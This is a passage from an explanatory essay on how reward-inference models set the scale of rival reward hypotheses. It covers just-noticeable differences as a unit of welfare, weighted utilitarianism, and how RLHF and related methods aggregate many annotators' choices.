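A modeller could keep these differences by dividing each hypothesis once by its range over the whole task. The model's predictions would still jump at zero, which Skalse and Abate's theorem shows is unavoidable for any useful model that ignores scale. If the passenger's only preference is for the safe route, the rescaled model with β = ln 9 predicts that they will take it 90% of the time, however slight the preference is. If they have no preference, the prediction drops to 50%.

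### What the likelihood can no longer show

When the likelihood ignores scale, the modeller can learn from choices what the passenger prefers, but not how much that preference matters compared with the one in another hypothesis. Suppose again that "comfort" (smooth route better by 1) and "safety" (safe route better by s) are equally probable at first. The modeller uses relative advantages with β = ln 4, so each hypothesis predicts that the passenger will take the route it favours 80% of the time.

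If the passenger takes the smooth route on eight trips out of ten, "comfort" becomes 4⁶, or 4,096, times as probable as "safety". The system still takes the safe route if s is greater than 4,096. Each further trip on the smooth route multiplies this threshold by four, but a large enough s can outweigh any finite record. In the Boltzmann model, however, a very large s would make those eight trips so improbable under "safety" that this hypothesis would lose its influence.

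The same applies to the scale of "safety" by itself. If the prior for s is uniform between 0 and some maximum, its posterior mean under "safety" is half that maximum, whatever the passenger does. Even two mistakes in ten, which limited the scale in the Boltzmann model, provide no information about it here.

The range also depends on which options the modeller lists. Suppose the coin toss also has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $10,000. This hardly changes the value of the gamble to someone with r = 1, but it triples the utility range. With λ = 10, contextual utility then predicts a 66% chance that they take the sure $50, instead of 88%.

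An extra option can change the evidence for one hypothesis against another. In the earlier example of the passenger's two routes, with β = ln 9 and s = 1, one trip on the smooth route favours "comfort" over "safety" by nine to one. Suppose there is also a dangerous shortcut, which is no better than the safe route under "comfort" and has a reward of −9 under "safety". The table gives the probability of taking the smooth route when all three are available.

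| Error model | Under "comfort" | Under "safety" | Evidence for "comfort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 82% | 10% | 8.2 to 1 |
| Relative advantages | 82% | 42% | 2.0 to 1 |

The shortcut makes the range under "safety" ten times as wide, so the difference between the other two routes looks small relative to it. The passenger may never have considered the shortcut, and the modeller may have listed it only because it was on the map. A modeller who uses relative advantages therefore needs a reason to think the list matches the routes the passenger considered.

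Šošić and colleagues don't need a common unit because they want to locate subgoals and predict the expert's actions. To predict an action, a system averages the action's probabilities under the different hypotheses, and these are already on the same scale. A system that acts on the posterior mean reward has to average the rewards themselves. Since the likelihood is the same for every positive rescaling, something else must set the scale of one hypothesis's rewards relative to another's.

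Reusing the range from the likelihood is a separate decision, just as requiring feature weights of length 1 was, and it can change what the system does. Suppose a system must choose between the sure $50 and the coin toss on someone's behalf, and is unsure whether their r is 0 or 2. In the original utilities, the gamble's expected utility is higher by 5 if r = 0, and the sure sum's is higher by 0.035 if r = 2, so the system takes the gamble whenever r = 0 has a probability above 0.7%. If it divides by the range first, it takes the gamble only when that probability is above 87.5%. With contextual utility as the error model, the original and rescaled utilities give every record of choices the same probability, so no amount of choice data could determine which threshold the system should use.

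## Whether the common unit is a fair way to compare values

A modeller who keeps a shared β avoids this problem, because the likelihood already gives every hypothesis a scale. But that scale then determines both the predicted consistency of the person's choices and how much each hypothesis counts when the system acts.

The passenger's trips can test the predictions. With β = 1, a safety advantage of 1 implies that the passenger takes the safe route on 73% of trips, and an advantage of 3 implies 95%, so a few dozen trips would usually tell the two apart. The trips can't test how much each hypothesis should count. To see why, give each hypothesis a separate factor m(R) for how much one unit of its reward matters:

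weighted mean reward of x = Σ P(R | D) × m(R) × R(x)

The factor m(R) doesn't appear in the likelihood, so observed choices give no evidence about it. The ordinary posterior mean sets it to 1 for every hypothesis. Suppose "comfort" and "safety" are equally probable, and the comfortable route scores 1 higher under "comfort" while the safe route scores 1 higher under "safety". The system is then indifferent between the routes. But if one unit of safety matters five times as much as one unit of comfort, the system should take the safe route, even though the model predicts the same trips in both cases.

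Setting m(R) to 1 for every reward hypothesis R makes the ethical assumption that two differences in reward matter equally if they influence choices equally. Economists have argued about this assumption since the nineteenth century, because comparing one person's gain with another's loss raises the same problem of scale.

### Just-noticeable differences

Narens and Luce (1983) quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling.

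In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth borrowed a unit for pleasure from the psychology of perception: the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, typically 75%. He held that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable," and regarded this as a first principle that nobody could prove.

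In the Bradley–Terry model, the just-noticeable difference, taken as the gap in reward at which a person picks the better option 75% of the time, is ln 3/β, or about 1.1/β. The common unit, 1/β, is the gap at which the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. A system that averages reward hypotheses in this unit therefore applies Edgeworth's principle, that just-noticeable differences count equally across people, to rival descriptions of one person.

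In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz used a similar idea to combine individual rankings. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of preference, and they counted a move from one level to the next equally for everyone. Under this rule, a new menu that moves one diner up three levels and another down two is an improvement. They treated this equal weighting as an ethical assumption.

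In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a proof that starts instead from the condition that x is better for society than y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. People with no preference may still lose slightly under x, as long as the loss is too small for them to notice.

Suppose there are four people, and measure each person's utility in steps, where a step is the largest difference that the person can't notice. If A and B gain slightly more than a step while C and D lose a step or less, society is better off. If C and D lose slightly more than a step while A and B gain a step or less, society is worse off. Assuming that social welfare changes continuously, it must stay the same when A and B gain exactly one step and C and D lose exactly one. The same is true for any other division into halves, so we can combine two such changes:

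| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so A's gain of two steps offsets D's loss of two. The same holds for any two people, so a measure of social welfare must add up everyone's steps with equal weight.

Accepting the condition about majorities means accepting much of the conclusion. The condition implies that a loss half the people can't notice never outweighs a gain the other half can barely notice. Someone who thinks an unnoticed loss can be more serious than a barely noticeable gain has no reason to accept the condition.

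Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same sum by considering one person at a time. In an example they take from Luce, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, however many grains it already contains, yet most people care how sweet their coffee is. Each person i therefore has a utility function uᵢ and a threshold δᵢ, and prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) is greater than δᵢ. Society has its own utility function u₀ and threshold δ₀.

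Their main condition, Consistency, applies when a change affects only one person's goods. Society must then prefer the change exactly when that person does. So whenever person i moves up by one threshold, society also moves up by one threshold, whatever everyone else has. For allocations that differ by whole thresholds, social utility must then be

u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀ / δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the bundle of goods that person i receives and c is a constant. If two people have the same utility function but one has half the other's threshold, that person gets twice the weight.

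The weights come from Consistency, the requirement that society ignore any change that the affected person can't notice. Without it, society could count some people's thresholds double, or combine utilities other than by adding them. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency implicitly requires society to treat people's thresholds equally. Their theorem is still informative, because it derives the adding of utilities from a condition that isn't stated in terms of addition. But it doesn't explain why one person's threshold should matter as much as another's.

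Two examples are meant to support the result. A disabled driver may notice every 100 metres between the car and the office, while a healthy colleague hardly notices the walk, so the disabled driver should get the reserved parking space. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice an extra dollar, which supports taxing the rich more heavily. In both examples, the person who notices more also plausibly suffers more, so the examples don't show whether noticing or suffering should count.

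### Finer discrimination and greater welfare

Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, objected that someone who can make finer distinctions doesn't necessarily gain more welfare from them. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case that raises the same difficulty, in which a connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many just-noticeable differences between the bottles, while the layperson perceives none. Counting these differences gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, and Argenziano and Gilboa accept that many people would find this unfair.

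They reply that it seems unfair because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and the connoisseur may have learned only by being rich enough to drink it. In their model, a person's sensitivity to good wine in the second of two periods is

A + B(1 − exp(−w))

where A is the initial sensitivity, B is the capacity to learn, and w is the amount of good wine that the person drank in the first period. If A = 0 and B = 2, one unit of good wine raises the layperson's sensitivity from 0 to about 1.26. It can therefore be worth giving the layperson some good wine early on, even though the connoisseur would notice it more at the time.

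This answers the complaint only for people who can learn. If A and B are both zero, the calculation gives all the good wine to the connoisseur. That may be acceptable for wine, since someone who can't taste the difference has little reason to want the good wine, but it is harder to accept for accident risk or contaminated water, which can badly harm people who can't detect it.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, mention another difficulty. Someone who wants as little sugar as possible in their coffee may be unable to taste small differences but could detect them with a kitchen scale. The scale lowers the person's detection threshold without changing what they want. Argenziano and Gilboa take no position on whether the person was truly indifferent before using the scale.

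An app that displays accident rates could do the same for the passenger. Suppose the passenger took the safe route on 73% of trips before installing the app and takes it on 95% afterwards. With β = 1, the inferred safety advantage rises from about 1 to about 3, even though the roads have not become more dangerous and the passenger does not care more about accidents.

Lapses of attention have the opposite effect. A 10% lapse rate raises the just-noticeable difference from 1.10/β to 1.25/β, so a person who is sometimes distracted would get about 12% less weight. They would get 22% less if the threshold were 90% instead of 75%, so the weights depend on a threshold that psychologists chose by convention.

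Ng accepts that preferences and welfare can diverge, and ultimately favours welfare when they do. Hausman, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, similarly distinguishes comparing how far the world matches what two people prefer from comparing how well off they are. Pearce (2022) holds in *Individual and Social Welfare* that a satisfying welfare economics has to involve human feelings. If welfare is what matters, just-noticeable differences in choice are only evidence about it, and the kitchen scale example shows that they can change when welfare doesn't.

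The idea of weighting people by sensitivity also has an ugly history. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, describes how Edgeworth's system distinguished between races, sexes and classes, and between humans and a gorilla called Pongo. Baccini argues that the system used the apparent neutrality of science to justify existing hierarchies. This history is a good reason to ask why some people appear more sensitive than others on a particular test, though it doesn't refute the idea.

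### Animal suffering and a favourite mug

The premise is easiest to judge when one person has two concerns that differ greatly in importance. Suppose a shopper cares a great deal about animal suffering but chooses erratically. On 50 shopping trips, she buys eggs from well-kept hens 31 times and from caged hens 19 times. At home, she uses her blue mug 99% of the time, although she says which mug she uses hardly matters to her.

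With β = 1, the difference between the eggs is 0.49 and the difference between the mugs is 4.6. The model therefore implies that the mug matters to her more than nine times as much as the hens do.

We can test this by offering her a choice between the blue mug plus eggs from caged hens and another mug plus eggs from well-kept hens. If the two rewards add up, the model predicts that she'll choose the second option less than 2% of the time. If she usually chooses it, one β can't describe both kinds of choice.

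This test is possible because she has both concerns at once. It can't be applied to the "comfort" and "safety" hypotheses, since at most one of them is true of the passenger.

Her erratic shopping is some evidence that her concern is weak, since people can exaggerate how much they care about a good cause, even to themselves. Suppose 60% of shoppers with a weak concern choose this erratically, and 30% of shoppers with a strong concern do. Her record then doubles the odds that her concern is weak. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, however, her 50 choices favour a difference of 0.49 over a difference of 4.6 by about 5 × 10²³ to one, because the model assumes the point in dispute, that a strong concern always leads to consistent choices.

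A modeller could get better evidence by removing possible obstacles to buying eggs from well-kept hens. If clearer labels raise the shopper's rate of buying them from 62% to 95%, she was probably misreading the boxes. If she still buys caged eggs just as often when the labels are clear and the prices are equal, it becomes more plausible that she cares only weakly about the hens. The modeller could also offer her a standing order for eggs from well-kept hens, to see what she chooses when she thinks about it once instead of 50 times in a hurry.

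Similarly, she may choose the blue mug 99% of the time out of habit or because it is at the front of the shelf. If she uses another mug without hesitation when the blue one is in the dishwasher, her consistency is weak evidence of how much she wants it.

Another reply is to let β differ between eggs and mugs, but then her choices no longer fix the relative size of the two concerns. If β for mugs is 1, the hens matter about as much as the mug when β for eggs is 0.1, and more than ten times as much when it is 0.01. Direct trade-offs or payments could determine the right ratio, but then they would provide the comparison instead of consistency.

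The shopper is also a difficult case for Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem. Ng points out that Consistency is convincing only if people care solely about their own consumption. If the shopper cares about hens, a change in what her neighbour eats can matter to her even when her own goods stay the same. Ng would repair the condition by holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods. The theorem then covers her, but data on people's own consumption are no longer enough to apply it.

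### Comparing the unit with its alternatives

The common unit still has two advantages. Choice rates are observable, so modellers don't have to guess how strongly someone feels. The unit also doesn't depend on the designer's notation. Reward differences inferred from choice rates are the same whether the modeller records money in dollars or cents. By contrast, requiring feature weights to have length 1 made the system's decision depend on how it counted accidents.

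Argenziano and Gilboa add that just-noticeable differences are hard to manipulate. People can pretend to be less sensitive than they are, but this lowers their weight, and they can't pretend to taste a difference they don't taste. This protection is much weaker for choices about values, where the options are often easy to tell apart. Someone who knows the system gives more weight to consistent choices can pick the same side every time and appear to have a very strong preference.

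The best argument for the unit may be that its alternatives also rely on conventions. One alternative is to compare people's values in money. Argenziano and Gilboa show that a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which richer people tend to get more weight. If everyone's utility from savings is the same multiple of the logarithm of those savings, each person's weight is proportional to their savings, so someone with $200,000 counts ten times as much as someone with $20,000. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar one vote" and contrast it with weighting just-noticeable differences equally, which they compare to "one person one vote".

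Another candidate is range normalization, which divides each hypothesis's rewards by their range. Listing the same outcome twice doesn't change this scale, but it can change one based on the average or variance of the rewards. If "comfort" and "safety" each rank only the two routes, the difference in reward between the routes becomes 1 under both, and the system follows the more probable hypothesis.

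Range normalization prevents a hypothesis from gaining influence just because it predicts more consistent choices. But it also treats a mild preference and a desperate one as equally important when each spans its hypothesis's full range. For example, a hypothesis that a person cares only about which mug they use and a hypothesis that they care only about preventing torture would both have a range of 1.

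| Unit | What it treats as equal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared β | Differences that lead to the same choice rate | Attention, skill and habit also affect the rate |
| Money | Differences that people would pay the same amount for | Gives more weight to richer people |
| Range | The distance from worst to best outcome | Ignores how much that distance matters |

The fact that all three are conventions doesn't favour a shared β. To prefer it, a modeller needs a reason to think that errors have similar causes under the hypotheses being compared. The modeller may have such a reason if the passenger sees comfort and safety as two scores on the same screen and takes equal care over both, but is much less likely to have one if safety takes more effort to judge than comfort.

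### Pooling many people's choices

The same premise affects the training of language models, where engineers usually fit one reward function to many people's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examine whether this serves those people well on average. Both assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with errors of the same size, so their standard of average utility adds up people's gains as Edgeworth did.

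Suppose two annotators care equally about accuracy. One picks the more accurate of two answers 95% of the time, and the other, who is working in a second language, picks it 73% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the inferred utility differences between the answers are about 3 and 1, so the fluent annotator counts about three times as much in the average.

Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Karni and Weymark explain that under the theorem's conditions on preferences between lotteries, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. They also report Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem does not provide a foundation for utilitarianism, which requires a way to compare utilities between people. A shared β provides such a comparison only by assumption.

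The standard method, which fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled choices, doesn't maximize average utility. Suppose one person prefers answer A and picks it 99% of the time, while several others prefer answer B and each pick it 62% of the time. Everyone makes the same number of comparisons. In average utility, the person who prefers A outweighs nine of the others, because the utility difference between the answers is 4.6 for that person and 0.49 for each of the others. The pooled fit, however, gives the higher score to whichever answer is chosen more often overall. The person who prefers A is 49 percentage points above an even split and each of the others is 12 points above it, so that person outweighs only four of them. The pooled fit therefore gives consistent people more weight than erratic people, but less than they have in average utility.

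Aouad and colleagues prove a general version for utilities that are weighted sums of features. If the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights are proportional to

E[w(θ) θ]

where θ is a user's own feature weights and E is the average over users. The factor w(θ) is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is the probability that the user picks the first answer. It is small for confident users, whose probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. With a single feature whose differences have a variance of 1, a user with θ = 1 contributes 0.21 and a user with θ = 10 contributes 0.39. The second user's preference is ten times as strong, but their influence is less than twice as large.

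The paper also states that the influence of extremely confident users falls to zero. This seems to be a mistake, because w(θ) shrinks only in inverse proportion to the size of θ. In the one-feature example, their product levels off at about 0.40. The method therefore limits the influence of very confident users but doesn't eliminate it.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst possible population. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the number of users grows without limit. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

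(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average.

The loss arises because choice probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. If they rose linearly with utility, an answer's share of wins would reveal its average advantage. Suppose that β = 5 and 90% of users value answer A at 0.05 and answer B at 0, while the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility (0.1 versus 0.045), yet A wins 50.7% of comparisons. A would win just as often if all users preferred it by about 0.005. With one anonymous comparison per user, choices alone can't distinguish these populations, though decision times might.

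The paper compares the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. The table gives both methods' distortion for large β, with and without a limit on how far training may move the model from its original behaviour.

| Method | No limit on change | Limit on change |
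|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

In this setting, direct preference optimization gives the same result as RLHF, so it has the same distortion. Nash learning's guarantee is the best possible for large β when each user makes one comparison. With several comparisons per user, the same lower limit still applies to both methods in the table.

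Utilities can differ by at most 1, so β is also the largest possible difference in common units. The guarantees therefore weaken as this maximum grows, and they would not hold without the cap on utilities. Like the shared β, the cap is an assumption about how one person's utilities compare with another's.

Aouad and colleagues obtain a better result by restricting how users may differ. Their sign estimator applies the same penalty whenever a reward function ranks a pair differently from a user's choice, whatever the size of the reward difference. It therefore follows the majority on each pair if some permitted reward function can do so. They prove that the resulting ranking agrees with average utility when users' deviations from the average are symmetric. Under this symmetry, users split evenly between two answers with the same average utility, and a majority chooses the answer with the higher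 average when the averages differ.

In tests on simulated personas based on real users, without requiring symmetry, the estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. The theorem recovers only the ranking of answers, or the direction of the feature weights, so it doesn't provide a scale for comparing one reward hypothesis with another.

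Assuming symmetry also rules out the case where averaging is most attractive, in which a minority has much more at stake. In an example based on one from the paper, 70% of users prefer answer A by 1 and 30% prefer answer B by 10. B's average utility is 2.3 higher, but users pick A in 51% of comparisons, so both the standard method and the sign estimator rank A first. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the 10 represents. In the model, a preference of 10 means that the minority picks A about once in 22,000 comparisons, while a preference of 1 means that the majority picks B 27% of the time. If B contains a medical error that would harm the majority and that the minority can't recognize, the minority's consistency is no reason to choose B.
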